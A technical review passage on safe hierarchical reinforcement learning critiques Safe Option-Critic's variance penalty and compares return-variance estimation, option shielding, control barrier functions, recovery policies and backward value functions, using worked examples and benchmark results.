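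3. It applies the stored penalty to the probability of the episode's first action, and updates the termination condition in the usual way.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 after every further action. If it returns to the starting state with the same option, it replaces the stored action and error with the new ones.

The gradient formula contains the penalty once, but the algorithm applies it at every step. An episode of 200 steps can push down the probability of its first action 200 times. The penalty's effective weight therefore depends on episode length, so a value of ψ that suits one task may be far too large for another.

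### What the error measures

The formal definition of the error turns out to capture very little. Jain and colleagues write it as

δ = R + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) U(s′, ω) − Q(s, ω, a),

where R is the reward received, P is the probability of reaching s′, and U(s′, ω) is the value of arriving there while running ω, allowing for the chance that ω stops. Their definition of the action's value is

Q(s, ω, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) U(s′, ω),

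where r(s, a) is the average reward. Substituting the second equation into the first cancels both sums and leaves δ = R − r(s, a). The objective therefore penalises noise in the first reward of the episode and nothing else. In the 2018 preprint, Jain and colleagues had r(s, a) in place of R in the error as well, which makes it exactly zero and removes the penalty altogether.

The algorithm does not have this fault, because it uses the value of the state the agent actually reached instead of the average over possible next states. For example, suppose an action earns nothing immediately and leads with equal chance to a state worth 20 or a state worth 0. With γ = 1 its value is 10. The formal error is 0, but the sampled error is +10 or −10, so its square is 100 and the algorithm penalises the gamble.

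However, the derivation no longer fits the algorithm. It assumes that the error is independent of the policy and the termination conditions. This is true of R − r(s, a), but the values of the next states depend on both. A different stopping rule could bring those two values closer together and reduce the squared error, so leaving the termination update unchanged no longer follows from the objective and is a simplification.

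Sampled errors also reflect the agent's own inaccurate predictions. If the goal gives a reward of 50, an agent that has learned nothing yet has an error of 50 when it first reaches the goal, which becomes 2,500 when squared. If this happens on the first step, the penalty discourages the best action available. Because squaring removes the sign, the penalty treats outcomes that are better than expected the same as those that are equally far below expectations.

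Neither version measures noise in later rewards. Suppose the first two steps are certain and the third earns a random reward with mean 0 and standard deviation 15. Once the agent has accurate values, the error at the first step is zero, although the return still varies a great deal. Jain and colleagues argue that the squared error still reflects later variability, because the estimate of Q changes as new rewards come in along the trajectory. This can happen during learning, when noisy rewards keep changing the estimates for later states and so cause errors in earlier ones. But the measured risk then depends on how fast the estimates move, even if the environment stays the same. An estimate that moves halfway towards each new sample of that reward keeps fluctuating with a standard deviation of about 8.7, compared with about 3.4 if it moves a tenth of the way.

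### Certain harm draws no penalty

If a state always gives a reward of −5, the agent learns to expect −5 and its error there is zero, so the safety term adds no penalty. The agent may still avoid the state because the loss lowers its return, but an ordinary option-critic agent would do so for the same reason.

A variance penalty can make the cleaning robot exceed a cost limit. Suppose its engineers subtract each near-contact from the reward, and that one route always brings 14 near-contacts while another brings 4 or 12 with equal chance. If the limit is 10 on average, the first route exceeds it and the second, with an average of 8, stays within it. The penalty favours the first route because its count never varies, and with a large enough ψ the agent would take it every evening.

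A penalty on variance can make the agent choose an option whose outcome is worse in every case. For example, one option might always lose 5, while another gains either 10 or nothing with equal probability. The second has a mean of 5 and a variance of 25, so with ψ = 0.5 it scores 5 − 12.5 = −7.5. The first has no variance and scores −5, so the agent would choose it.

The method therefore suits tasks where the dangerous states are also the unpredictable ones, for example when a robot crosses a slippery floor and sometimes falls. Even for these tasks, Jain and colleagues prove no bound on the variance of the return, the frequency of bad outcomes or visits to dangerous states.

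### Two navigation tasks

The first experiments used environments in which unpredictability was the only danger. In a grid of four rooms, Jain and colleagues placed a patch of frozen states in one hallway. Entering a frozen state earned a random reward with mean 0 and standard deviation 15, entering an ordinary one earned 0, and reaching the goal earned 50. One move in five was random. An agent that maximizes only the average return has no reason to avoid the frozen states unless crossing them makes the route longer. The agents learned four options over 500 episodes of at most 500 steps, and the researchers repeated the training 50 times.

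With ψ = 0.1, the return varied less across the 50 trials than with ordinary option-critic. In tests after training, the ordinary agents used both hallways about equally, while the agents with the penalty mostly used the one without ice. By a rough calculation, the detour is worthwhile because it loses less value than the penalty would subtract. If the goal is 20 steps away, its discounted value at γ = 0.99 is about 41, and a ten-step detour reduces it by about 4. A frozen state has a reward variance of 225, so the penalty for entering one on the first step is 0.1 × 225 = 22.5.

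The penalty applies only to the start of an episode, but the agents learned to avoid the ice even when they started far away, probably because each episode began in a random state. Every state next to the ice was sometimes the starting state, so the agent would learn there not to step onto the ice. Routes through that hallway would then become slower and less valuable, which would steer agents from further away towards the other hallway. A robot that always starts from its charger would not benefit from random starting states.

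The comparison also changed more than ψ, because Jain and colleagues tuned the step sizes separately for the two methods. The step size for the value estimates was 0.5 with the penalty and 0.1 without it, and the step size for the termination conditions was ten times larger with the penalty. Separate tuning compares the two methods fairly at their best, but it makes the effect of the penalty harder to isolate. A further plot gives better evidence because only ψ varies. In that plot, ψ = 0.1 had the highest mean return and a much smaller spread.

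The individual options were less safe than the agent as a whole. Each option avoided the ice in only part of the grid, and Jain and colleagues found the combined policy more reasonable than any single option. This result fits poorly with their suggestion that a hierarchy is safe because all of its parts are. The policy over options had no safety term of its own, yet it seems to have used each option mainly where that option behaved well.

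Their other navigation task, puddle world, is a continuous square with a puddle in the middle. Each action moves the agent by 0.05, plus some noise, and steps taken from the puddle earn a random reward with mean 0 and standard deviation 8. The researchers again ran 50 trials with random starting points, training agents with two options. With a penalty weight of ψ = 0.015, returns varied less across trials and the agents visited the puddle less often. This weight is less than a sixth of the one used in the four rooms. Episodes could last 5,000 steps instead of 500, so the penalty could be applied more times, which may be one reason a smaller weight worked, although the two tasks differ in many other ways.

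Both experiments show that the method can lower the variance of the return when high-variance states are easy to identify and another route exists. They did not test whether it reduces harm that is certain, or harm that is frequent and small.

### Three Atari games

Atari games are a harder test, because the designer doesn't decide where the randomness is. Jain and colleagues added the penalty to A2OC, a version of option-critic for deep neural networks that charges the agent a small cost for switching options too often. They trained each agent on 80 million frames with four options and tested it on 100 games, and they report averages over five training runs. These are the mean scores, with the standard deviation in brackets:

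| ψ | Ms. Pacman | Amidar | Q*Bert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,285 (757) | 761 (204) | 16,881 (6,107) |
| 0.05 | 2,481 (909) | 569 (159) | 17,642 (3,347) |
| 0.10 | 2,711 (599) | 925 (212) | 14,490 (5,962) |
| 0.15 | 2,056 (468) | 781 (169) | 1,478 (962) |
| 0.25 | 2,290 (855) | 459 (108) | 298 (134) |

In each game, the agent scored higher with the penalty than without it for at least one value of ψ. At the best value for each game, the mean score rose by 19% in Ms. Pacman, 22% in Amidar and 5% in Q*Bert. But Jain and colleagues chose ψ separately for each game, and no single value improved all three scores. Using 0.10 in every game would have lowered the Q*Bert score by 14%, and using 0.05 would have lowered the Amidar score by 25%.

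The penalty reduced variance less consistently than the abstract suggests. At the best ψ, the standard deviation fell by about a fifth in Ms. Pacman and by almost half in Q*Bert, but rose slightly in Amidar. Even in Amidar, it fell as a share of the mean, from 27% to 23%. In Ms. Pacman, the standard deviation was higher at ψ = 0.05 than with no penalty, so raising ψ did not reliably make the agent more predictable.

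The last row of the table shows a danger of judging safety by variance alone. At ψ = 0.25, the agent's Q*Bert scores had by far the smallest spread, 134 points, because it almost always scored very little. Jain and colleagues report that agents with a high ψ explored less and performed poorly, and that values above 0.3 made them extremely risk-averse.

There are other reasons for caution. The penalty's advantage appeared mainly in the test games. During training, the Ms. Pacman agent with the penalty improved only marginally on the baseline, and in Q*Bert the two were level. A3C, a flat method, had a published Q*Bert score of 21,308, higher than that of any option-based agent. The preprint by Jain and colleagues contains the same scores and standard deviations, but its table caption mentions the 100 test games and not the five training runs. The number of runs behind the table matters because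 results in deep reinforcement learning can differ greatly from one training run to another.

It is also unclear how the penalty would improve play. An Atari game starts from much the same screen each time, and the published update penalises only the first decision. A neural network shares parameters between states, so the penalty could influence later play indirectly, but no experiment tests this. Jain and colleagues looked at sample games instead. In Ms. Pacman, their agent went for the power pellets, which make the ghosts flee, and survived longer than the baseline. They take this as a sign that the agent had learned where the game's rewards vary. This fits the higher scores, but a few recorded games can't show that the penalty was the reason.

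Jain and colleagues acknowledge the method's main weakness, which is that it considers only the first state-option pair, and propose extending controllability to every pair along the trajectory. They also suggest increasing ψ gradually, so that the agent can explore early on, and restricting where options can start instead of making all of them available everywhere. In the preprint, they also considered having the upper level choose options according to how much controllability a part of the environment requires.

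### Penalising the variance of the whole return

A better measure was already available. In the discussion of their results, Jain and colleagues cite Sherstan, Bennett and colleagues (2018), in *Directly Estimating the Variance of the λ-Return Using Temporal-Difference Methods*, as support for using the squared error. That work does use it, but as one of two terms. With σ for the variance of the return, the equation for a complete return is

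σ(s) = E[δ² + γ² σ(s′)].

The squared error covers the surprise in the present step, and σ(s′) covers everything after it. Safe Option-Critic keeps δ² and drops the rest.

To derive the equation, let D be the return from the present state minus its expected value, and let D′ be the same quantity one step later. Then D = δ + γD′. Squaring both sides gives D² = δ² + γ²D′² + 2γδD′, and the last term averages to zero because D′ is zero on average whatever the next state. In the earlier example, where two steps with certain outcomes precede a reward of standard deviation 15, δ² is 0 at the first step but the variance of the return is 0.99⁴ × 225, or about 216.

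An agent can learn σ directly, in the same way as an ordinary value, with δ² as the reward and γ² as the discount factor. The older approach estimates the average squared return and subtracts the square of the average return. Sherstan and colleagues found that this can give negative variances early in learning, when the two estimates improve at different speeds. In a penalised objective, a negative variance would act as a bonus. They also showed that the direct equation holds approximately when the value estimates are imperfect. Its two sides differ by at most 3ε if the squared error of the value estimate and a related covariance term are both at most ε.

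Jain (2019), in *Safe Policy Learning with Constrained Return Variance*, turned this measure into a learning rule, first for flat policies and then for the option-critic. Jain and Precup give a fuller account for options in *Learning Options using Constrained Return Variance*. They treat the state and the current option as one enlarged state, so the variance equation still applies when the agent switches options.

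All three parts of the agent now respond to variance:

- The intra-option policy favours actions with a high value of Q − ψσ, at every step and not only the first.
- The termination condition compares the variance of continuing with the average variance of choosing again. Suppose continuing is worth 1 more than choosing again but has a variance 40 higher. With ψ = 0.1 the net advantage is 1 − 4 = −3, so the option becomes more likely to stop.
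- The policy over options also ranks options by Q − ψσ, so it can reject one that is profitable but erratic.

This repairs the two main gaps in Safe Option-Critic, which ignores later steps and has no safety term at the upper level. However, Jain and Precup's written proof averages the error over the possible next states, which again removes the effect of which state the agent reaches. The equation is correct only for the sampled error, which their algorithm does use. The algorithm has a separate flaw, which is that it can combine estimates from two different options. When an option may stop, the target for the value estimate uses the next option with the highest value, and the target for the variance estimate uses the one with the lowest variance. If one option has a value of 10 and a variance of 100, and another has a value of 2 and no variance, the agent plans as if it could have a value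 of 10 with no variance.

The experiments have a cleaner design than the earlier ones. In the four rooms, Jain and Precup used the same step sizes with and without the penalty, so the difference in results comes from ψ. They also measured the variance of the return directly, by running each trained policy 100 times from every starting state and averaging over 25 training runs. This separates variation between episodes from variation between training runs, which the spread reported in the earlier paper combines. With ψ = 0.1, the variance was lower and the sampled paths went around the ice. Adding the penalty to a version of option-critic for continuous control gave more consistent returns across ten runs on two simulated robots, Half Cheetah and Humanoid Standup. Jain and Precup's *Safe Hierarchical Policy Optimization using Constrained Return Variance in Options* adds a third robot, Ant,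 and uses ψ = 0.5 in the four rooms.

The closest thing to a guarantee is a proof for flat policies in *Variance Penalized On-Policy and Off-Policy Actor-Critic* (Jain, Patil and colleagues, 2021). It shows that the algorithm converges to a locally optimal policy in finite problems when it learns from its own current behaviour, provided the value estimates learn fastest, the variance estimates more slowly and the policy slowest of all. The result concerns the penalised objective, so it does not bound the remaining variance. In tests on simulated robots, the penalty lowered the variance but slightly reduced average return, and in the four rooms a very high ψ again suppressed exploration. Jain and Precup offer no convergence proof for options, where the termination conditions and the policy over options change at the same time.

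In the follow-up, agents still receive a single reward that mixes gains and harms, with no separate cost signal or limit d, and a certain loss still has no variance. But an estimate of the variance over the whole episode could help with a budget if it measured the variance of the cost. Suppose the robot's total cost has a mean of 4 and a variance of 9, and the limit is 10. By Cantelli's inequality, the probability of reaching the limit is at most 9 / (9 + 6²) = 20%, compared with at most 40% if only the mean is known. Reducing the bound to 5% would require a variance of about 1.9. Jain and Precup do not use their estimate in this way.

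### Replacing variance with a probability of safety

Some later work on safe options has moved away from variance. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues, 2026) describes Safe Option-Critic as a trade-off between return and the variability of outcomes. The paper instead estimates the probability that an option will finish without breaking a safety rule written by the designer, for example that a car must not enter a cell occupied by a pedestrian. A variance penalty overlooks a collision that is certain to happen, but here an option that leads to one has a safety probability of zero.

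The method estimates an option's chance of finishing safely by multiplying the safety probabilities of its individual steps and averaging the product over the ways the option might run. The agent learns this estimate from experience by temporal-difference updates, without a model of the environment. It then multiplies the upper level's probability of choosing each option by that option's estimate and rescales the results to sum to one. Suppose the upper level would choose option A with probability 0.8 and option B with probability 0.2, and A has a 0.3 chance of finishing safely while B has a 0.9 chance. After the correction, it chooses A with probability 0.57 and B with probability 0.43. The correction makes the agent choose dangerous options less often but doesn't forbid them, and it has no effect if all the options are equally dangerous.

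Ascari and colleagues tested this in a simulated city where each option drives to the next intersection in one direction. On a large map, an agent that learned the safety estimates during training broke the rules 83% less often than one that used a Lagrange multiplier over the same options. With estimates learned beforehand, violations were close to zero. On a smaller map, where the car sometimes repeated its previous move, violations fell by 80% with estimates learned during training and by 99% with estimates learned beforehand. These figures are averages over ten runs, but they come from a single simulator with noise-free sensors and correct rules. The comparison did not include Safe Option-Critic. The four options were also fixed in advance, so the results don't show how well the approach would work while the options are still changing.

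The estimate also covers only what happens before the option ends. An option that drives safely to an intersection gets a high rating even if every road onwards is dangerous, because what happens next counts toward the next option's rating.

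## Checking every step with recovery policies and control barrier functions

Ascari and colleagues' shield influences which option starts but does nothing while the option runs. A stricter approach checks every primitive action and immediately replaces any that is unsafe. The check can use a known model of how the agent moves or a learned prediction of danger. With a known model, the usual tool is the control barrier function, which comes from control engineering.

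### A barrier in one dimension

A control barrier function b assigns a number to each state, zero or positive where the agent is safe and negative where it is not. Suppose the state s changes at the rate f(s) + g(s)a, where f(s) is the motion that happens whatever the agent does and g(s) determines how the action a affects it. The rate of change of b is then ∇b(s)·(f(s) + g(s)a), and the agent may only take actions that satisfy

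∇b(s)·(f(s) + g(s)a) + α(b(s)) ≥ 0,

where α is a strictly increasing function with α(0) = 0. Far from danger, b is large and may fall quickly. At the boundary, where b = 0, it may not fall at all. An agent that starts in the safe set and always satisfies this inequality therefore stays in the safe set.

Take a robot that drives straight towards a staircase at speed v and can brake at up to 2 m/s². Its distance x from the edge is a poor barrier, because a robot half a metre away at 2 m/s still has a positive distance but can't stop in time. Subtracting the stopping distance gives a better one, b = x − v²/4. If a is the robot's acceleration, b changes at the rate −v − va/2. With α(b) = 0.5b, the inequality becomes

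a ≤ b/v − 2.

Suppose the running option calls for an acceleration of 1 m/s², and a filter replaces it with the nearest permitted value. At a speed of 2 m/s, this happens:

| Distance to the edge | b | Highest permitted acceleration | Action after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 m | 8 | 2 m/s² | Accelerate at 1 m/s², as the option proposed |
| 5 m | 4 | 0 | Hold the speed |
| 3 m | 2 | −1 m/s² | Brake at 1 m/s² |
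| 1 m | 0 | −2 m/s² | Brake at 2 m/s², the maximum |

The choice of α determines how early the filter acts. Two metres from the edge, the robot must brake at 1.5 m/s², but it could still hold its speed with α(b) = 2b, which is also safe.

The permitted acceleration does not depend on which option is running. If all options share one barrier, they all keep the robot inside the same safe set, so state-wise safety carries over from one option to the next.

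### Skills with barriers built in

In *HMARL-CBF*, Ahmad, Sabouni and colleagues (2025) use control barrier functions in a hierarchy that controls many vehicles at once. They want constraints to hold at every moment, so they reject the CMDP, which ensures safety only on average. Each skill is an option with a time limit. In the driving tests, a vehicle can cruise, speed up, yield, or change lane left or right. It picks a new skill when its current one ends, without waiting for the other vehicles to finish theirs.

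At every step, the lower level finds its action by solving a quadratic program, an optimisation problem with a quadratic objective and linear constraints that a computer can solve quickly. There are two kinds of constraint:

- A barrier condition for each nearby vehicle, obstacle and road boundary. The action must satisfy all of these.
- A progress condition for each target of the skill, such as a desired speed. It uses a control Lyapunov function, for example V = (v − v_target)², which should shrink over time. The program may relax this condition at a price.

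If the instruction is "speed up" but there is a slow car ahead, the vehicle therefore drives more slowly than instructed to keep its distance. For the robot near the stairs, minimising (a − 1)² under the barrier condition gives the actions in the table.

A neural network sets the program's parameters from what the vehicle observes and the skill it is running. The parameters include the weights in the objective, the strength of each α and the size of the safety zones. Reinforcement learning trains this network by calculating how the program's solution changes with each parameter. The barriers are active from the first training step, so the lower level learns to drive with them in place.

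Ahmad and colleagues prove that the vehicles stay safe if they start safe and their actions always satisfy the barrier conditions. In practice this requires several things:

- The designer must know the equations of motion, in a form where the action enters linearly or after a reformulation that makes it do so. The barriers in the driving tests use a simplified bicycle model, whereas a physics engine moves the simulated cars. Ahmad and colleagues suggest robust barriers for cases where the model is uncertain.
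- Each constraint must hold when it first appears. A car that comes into sensor range already too close violates this assumption.
- A permitted action must exist. The robot near the stairs can always brake fully, but a car with one vehicle braking in front and another closing in from behind may have no action that satisfies every condition. The proof does not rule this out.

The theorem also applies to continuous time, while the simulated cars act in steps of 0.2 seconds.

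### Success rates in dense traffic

The main tests used MetaDrive, a driving simulator, with 15 to 40 vehicles in each of five road layouts. A vehicle succeeded if it reached its destination without crashing or leaving the road. Crashed vehicles stayed in place for two seconds as obstacles, and new vehicles kept arriving. The table gives the share of vehicles that succeeded, averaged over five training runs with five test episodes each. MFPO and CoPo are flat multi-agent methods, while MAPPO-Lagrangian and MACPO are flat methods for constrained problems. The last two columns show the hierarchical method with one part changed.

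| Layout | Better of MFPO and CoPo | Better of MAPPO-Lagrangian and MACPO | HMARL-CBF | With random choice of skills | With skills that have no barriers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merging | 0.48 | 0.34 | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0 |
| Intersection | 0.73 | 0.17 | 0.97 | 0.86 | 0.14 |
| Roundabout | 0.85 | 0.23 | 0.99 | 0.68 | 0 |
| Bottleneck | 0.75 | 0.16 | 0.99 | 0.65 | 0 |
| Tollgate | 0.11 | 0.00 | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0 |

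The barriers matter most, because almost every vehicle fails without them. But a safe lower level is not enough to get every vehicle through a bottleneck, since success drops by up to 34 percentage points when the upper level picks skills at random. When Ahmad and colleagues kept the barriers but fixed the program's parameters at the edge of their permitted range, success fell to 0.52 in merging and to zero in the other four layouts.

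The gap between the hierarchical method and the baselines is less informative than it looks, because the hierarchical method had a vehicle model and five hand-designed skills that the baselines lacked. The baselines, however, could draw on more than 2,000 hours of individual driving experience. A flat policy with the same barriers would have been a more useful baseline in these layouts. Ahmad and colleagues did compare their method with DGPPO, a flat method that also uses barrier functions, in separate tests with simulated lidar robots, and they report high success and high reward.

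The abstract claims a success rate of at least 95%, but some of the results are lower. At the intersection, a version that trains vehicles in groups reached 93%, and the main version reached 94% with 40 vehicles instead of 30. With lanes 3.25 metres wide instead of 3.5, success there fell to 90%, because some cars got stuck while changing lanes and others hit the road boundary. Getting stuck is compatible with the theorem, but the road boundary is one of the constraints, so at least one of the theorem's assumptions must have failed in the runs where cars hit it.

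With a newly trained upper level, the skills that vehicles learned at the intersection achieved a success rate of 0.96 in both merging and the roundabout, compared with 0.99 for skills trained in those scenarios. This supports the idea that the lower level provides step-by-step safety and continues to do so when the upper level is replaced.

### A task option and a recovery option

*Recovery RL* (2020) replaces the equations of motion with learned predictions. It trains a task policy that maximises reward alone and a recovery policy that guides the agent to safety when a violation is likely. Before learning the task, it uses recorded data to learn which situations lead to violations. It traded off violations and successes 2 to 20 times more efficiently than earlier methods in simulation, and 3 times more efficiently on a physical robot.

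*Uniformly Safe RL with Objective Suppression for Multi-Constraint Safety-Critical Applications* (Zhou, Booher and colleagues, 2024) extends this to several constraints. For each constraint i, a safety critic Qᵢ(s, a) estimates the expected discounted number of future violations after action a in state s. At every step, the task policy proposes an action. The agent carries it out if every Qᵢ is at most a threshold ε. Otherwise, the recovery policy chooses the action. With ε = 0.2, estimates of 0.05 collisions and 0.3 lane departures would trigger the switch, because the lane-departure estimate exceeds the threshold.

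Zhou and colleagues describe the two policies as options. They say the task option stops when the agent violates a constraint, and the recovery option runs until no constraint is violated. The algorithm actually switches earlier, based on a prediction that depends on both the state and the proposed action. An initiation set contains only states, so the algorithm fits the options framework only loosely. The description is still useful because it shows that the upper level reconsiders at every step and never commits to the task option.

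A recovery policy has difficulty when constraints conflict. In one experiment, a simulated four-legged "ant" had to reach a target without hitting obstacles or collapsing. When Zhou and colleagues gave collapsing a high weight, the recovery policy ignored obstacles. When they gave it a low weight, the ant tended to collapse in front of them. Their remedy, Objective Suppression, trains both policies with the score

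exp(−κ Σ Qᵢ) × Q_R − Σ wᵢQᵢ²,

where Q_R is the expected reward, the wᵢ are fixed weights and κ controls how strongly risk suppresses reward. Suppose the predicted risks are 0.1 and 0.3. With κ = 3, the reward keeps only 30% of its weight, because exp(−1.2) ≈ 0.3. Squaring makes the second risk count nine times as much as the first if their weights are equal, so training concentrates on whichever danger is greater in the current state.

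The aim is to keep every Qᵢ below ε in every state the agent can reach, which is stricter than a CMDP's limit on average cost from the start. However, ε does not appear in the score, so training does not steer the risks towards that limit. Zhou and colleagues also train the safety critic together with the policies instead of beforehand, so early in training the switch depends on a critic that has seen few accidents.

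These are the average results for the ant over five training runs:

| Method | Task reward | Collisions | Collapses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted penalties in the reward | 1,134 | 69.7 | 0.39 |
| Recovery RL | 1,280 | 6.5 | 0.42 |
| With Objective Suppression, κ = 3 | 1,215 | 4.4 | 0.43 |
| With Objective Suppression, κ = 1 | 1,176 | 2.9 | 0.54 |

With κ = 3, collisions fell by a third and reward fell by 5%. Collisions and reward were both higher than at κ = 1, although a higher κ suppresses reward more strongly and would be expected to lower both. Raising κ therefore does not reliably make the agent more cautious, and Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that it remains an important parameter to tune.

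On the driving benchmark Safe Bench, the method averaged 0.078 collisions, compared with 0.24 for Recovery RL, and had 61% fewer lane violations. Reward fell by a third, from 124.8 to 83.2, though Zhou and colleagues call the loss small. The reward comes from progress along the route, so part of the improvement may come from driving less. Collisions per unit of reward fell by about half, compared with two thirds for the raw count. The Safe Bench figures come from only three training runs. On real driving data from the company Nuro, a variant of the method reduced the collision rate by 2% and harsh braking by 38% compared with Recovery RL, and Nuro then deployed it on a fleet of vehicles.

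### Keeping a controller close to its plan

A planner with a map can choose safe subgoals, but the controller's route between them may still be unsafe. *HiSaRL* (Xiong, Agarwal and Jagannathan, 2022) therefore estimates how far the controller might stray. It learns a Lyapunov function V, which is zero at the current subgoal, positive elsewhere, and should fall at every step as the controller approaches. If it does, a robot that starts where V is below a constant C stays in that region. The planner accepts only subgoals whose regions contain no obstacle.

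While the robot is inside the region of its last subgoal or its next one, it heads for the next one. If it drifts out of both regions, the shield sends it back towards the last subgoal. This needs no separate recovery policy, but the robot turns back only after it has left the protected area. In a test with simulated cats 30 cm from the planned path, the robot stayed within 15 cm of the path even when an attacker added noise to the controller's inputs. It first hit a cat when the attacker also corrupted the input to V, disturbed 60% of the steps and used the largest noise.

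*Model-free Neural Lyapunov Control for Safe Robot Navigation* (Xiong, Eappen and colleagues, 2022), a follow-up, presents a method that acts before the robot drifts out. At every step, the method moves the target along the planned path so that a circle around the target contains the robot's possible positions but no hazard. Across four robots and three levels of difficulty, the robots entered a hazard in 0–8% of runs and reached the goal in 92–100%. On the hardest maps, a simulated quadruped reached the goal in 92% of runs. With the same planner and a controller that had learned only from penalties, it reached the goal in 10% of runs and entered a hazard in 44%.

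The experiments also show that adding an upper level can make a cautious lower level less safe. On the hardest maps, a quadruped trained by constrained policy optimisation, a flat method for CMDPs, never reached the goal and entered hazards in 9% of runs. When it followed the planner's waypoints, it still never reached the goal, and it entered hazards in 59% of runs. Xiong and colleagues explain that waypoints lead a robot through more of the map, which exposes it to more hazards.

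Neither version gives a guarantee, because V is learned and the equations of motion are unknown. In the follow-up, the conditions on V held on 97.6% of the quadruped's sampled steps. At that rate, they would fail on about 21 steps of a typical 880-step trip across the hardest map. Most of these failures are probably harmless, but the argument that the robot never leaves its region holds only if V decreases at every step.

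### Blocked options and wrong estimates

Checking every step removes the delay that call-and-return execution causes, so the robot can slow down as soon as people step out of the lift. But the lower level may be unable to finish the option the upper level selected. For example, a car can't speed up behind a slow lorry, and the cleaning robot can't cross the corridor while a group stands in the way.

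HMARL-CBF has two safeguards against this. It can relax the progress conditions, so a conflict between speed and distance doesn't leave the program without a solution. It also ends a blocked skill at the time limit, which lets the upper level choose another. This helps if a different skill, such as a lane change, can free the vehicle, but the cars that got stuck on the narrow lanes still ran out of time.

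A filter also changes what an option achieves. Suppose a crossing normally takes 20 steps and ends at the meeting room, but on three evenings out of ten, people block the way and a time limit of 30 steps ends the crossing halfway. If engineers add the filter after training, the upper level still plans as if the robot will be at the meeting room after 20 steps. The crossing now takes 23 steps on average, and the robot often ends up in the wrong place. The estimates C(s, ω) and p(s′, k | s, ω) are therefore both wrong, even though the robot has never come too close to anyone.

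Ahmad and colleagues reduce this problem by training both levels together with the barriers active, so the upper level learns from what the filtered skills do. They also propose adding a share of the upper level's advantage to the lower level's reward, which favours ways of carrying out a skill that help the whole task. The estimates can still lag while the lower level is changing. Some evidence suggests that filtering reduces a hierarchy's performance less than a flat policy's. *Safe Robot Navigation Using Constrained Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2022) adds a safety layer to the lower level of a simulated robot and reports that this design retained performance better than a constrained flat model.

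### Costs that add up unnoticed

Step-by-step checks do not enforce a budget, such as the cleaning robot's 10 units of cost an evening. A barrier half a metre from people, where cost begins, would stop the robot from using any of its budget, even to squeeze past someone in a narrow doorway. A barrier at 20 cm would prevent collisions, but the robot could stay 30 cm from someone for 100 steps and use ten times its budget without violating the barrier condition.

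The safety critic in Objective Suppression comes closer to limiting total cost, because it predicts the discounted total of future violations. If every Qᵢ stayed below ε, the expected discounted number of violations from the start of the episode would also be below ε. But the threshold is the same in every state, so a robot that has already had nine near-contacts is allowed as many expected violations in the rest of the episode as one that has had none.

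## Estimating the cost already incurred with backward value functions

A safety critic does not account for the cost already incurred, but an agent can learn to estimate that too. In *Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Hard Exploration Problems*, Pankayaraj and Varakantham (2023) present HiLiTE, a method that uses such an estimate to enforce a single cost limit over the whole episode in a two-level agent. The method is meant to keep the agent within the limit while it is still learning. The estimate and several of its weaknesses come from earlier work on flat policies.

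### Past cost plus future cost

Satija, Amortila and Pineau (2020), in *Constrained Markov Decision Processes via Backward Value Functions*, define the backward value of a state as the expected cost that the agent has incurred by the time it gets there, including the cost of the state itself. Write B(s) for the backward value, c(s) for the cost of being in s, and K(s) for the cost-to-go, which here also includes c(s). Without discounting,

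B(s) = E[ c(sₜ) + c(sₜ₋₁) + … + c(s₀) | sₜ = s ].

Adding B(s) and K(s) counts the present step twice, so the expected total for the episode is B(s) + K(s) − c(s). The limit on the episode then becomes a condition at each state:

B(s) + K(s) − c(s) ≤ d.

For example, suppose the cleaning robot's evening has three steps and a limit of 10. The robot first takes either the main corridor or the back passage, with equal probability, then crosses the lobby, and finally cleans the front office.

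| Place | Cost there, c | Backward value, B | Cost-to-go, K | B + K − c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main corridor | 6 | 6 | 12 | 12 |
| Back passage | 2 | 2 | 8 | 8 |
| Lobby | 1 | 5 | 6 | 10 |
| Front office | 5 | 10 | 5 | 10 |

The last column gives the average total cost of evenings when the robot passes through that place. The average over all evenings is 10, so the policy satisfies the CMDP, but it fails the condition in the main corridor because evenings that include the corridor average 12. The robot could fix this by cleaning a quiet archive, at a cost of 1, instead of the front office on half of its evenings. The corridor average would fall to 10, but the average over all evenings would fall to 8, leaving 2 units of the budget unused. Satija and colleagues acknowledge that their conditions are generally stricter than the original limit and may lead to a worse policy than necessary.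 They leave open how large the loss is.

The agent can learn B by temporal-difference updates, much as it learns ordinary values. After a move from s to s′, the target for B(s′) is c(s′) + B(s). When the robot enters the lobby from the main corridor, the target is 1 + 6 = 7, and when it enters from the back passage, the target is 3, so the estimate settles around 5. Formally, B is the value function of a process that runs backwards in time, with probabilities given by Bayes' rule:

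P(previous state s | present state s′) = P(s′ | s) η(s) / η(s′),

where η(s) is the long-run share of time that the agent spends in s. Satija and colleagues prove that ordinary experience, collected forwards, gives the right averages if every policy can eventually reach every state from every other and visits each of them with a stable long-run frequency. *Learning Retrospective Knowledge with Reverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) uses the same kind of estimate to work out how much energy a small drone has consumed since its last charge.

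### A safety guarantee that requires tiny updates

To improve its policy π, the agent solves a small linear program in each state:

maximise Σ π(a | s) Q(s, a) subject to Σ π(a | s) Q_c(s, a) + B(s) − c(s) ≤ d.

Here Q and Q_c are the expected reward and cost from s onwards after action a, and the sums are over actions. All these estimates describe the old policy, so they become less accurate as the policy changes. Satija and colleagues therefore limit the share of probability that may move between actions in any state. If the old policy meets the limit, the new one does too, provided that this share is at most

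(d − K(s₀)) / (2 c_max T²),

where c_max is the highest possible cost of one step and T is the length of the episode.

This bound is very small in practice. In one of the tests, the limit is 20, each pit adds a cost of 10 and an episode can last 200 steps. If the current policy has an expected cost of 10, the bound is 10 / (2 × 10 × 200²) = 0.0000125. At that rate, switching completely from one action to another in a single state would take 80,000 updates. If the current policy's expected cost already equals the limit, the bound is zero and the policy can't change. The proof uses only the size of the change, so any update this small would be safe even if the agent had no backward values.

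Satija and colleagues also prove that the expected return never falls from one policy to the next, but the proof assumes that the current policy satisfies the condition in every state. In the example, the robot's policy violates this condition in the main corridor. The robot has no other action to choose there, so the linear program for the corridor has no solution, even though the policy as a whole is within the limit. Only a different choice in the lobby would help, but the condition already holds in the lobby.

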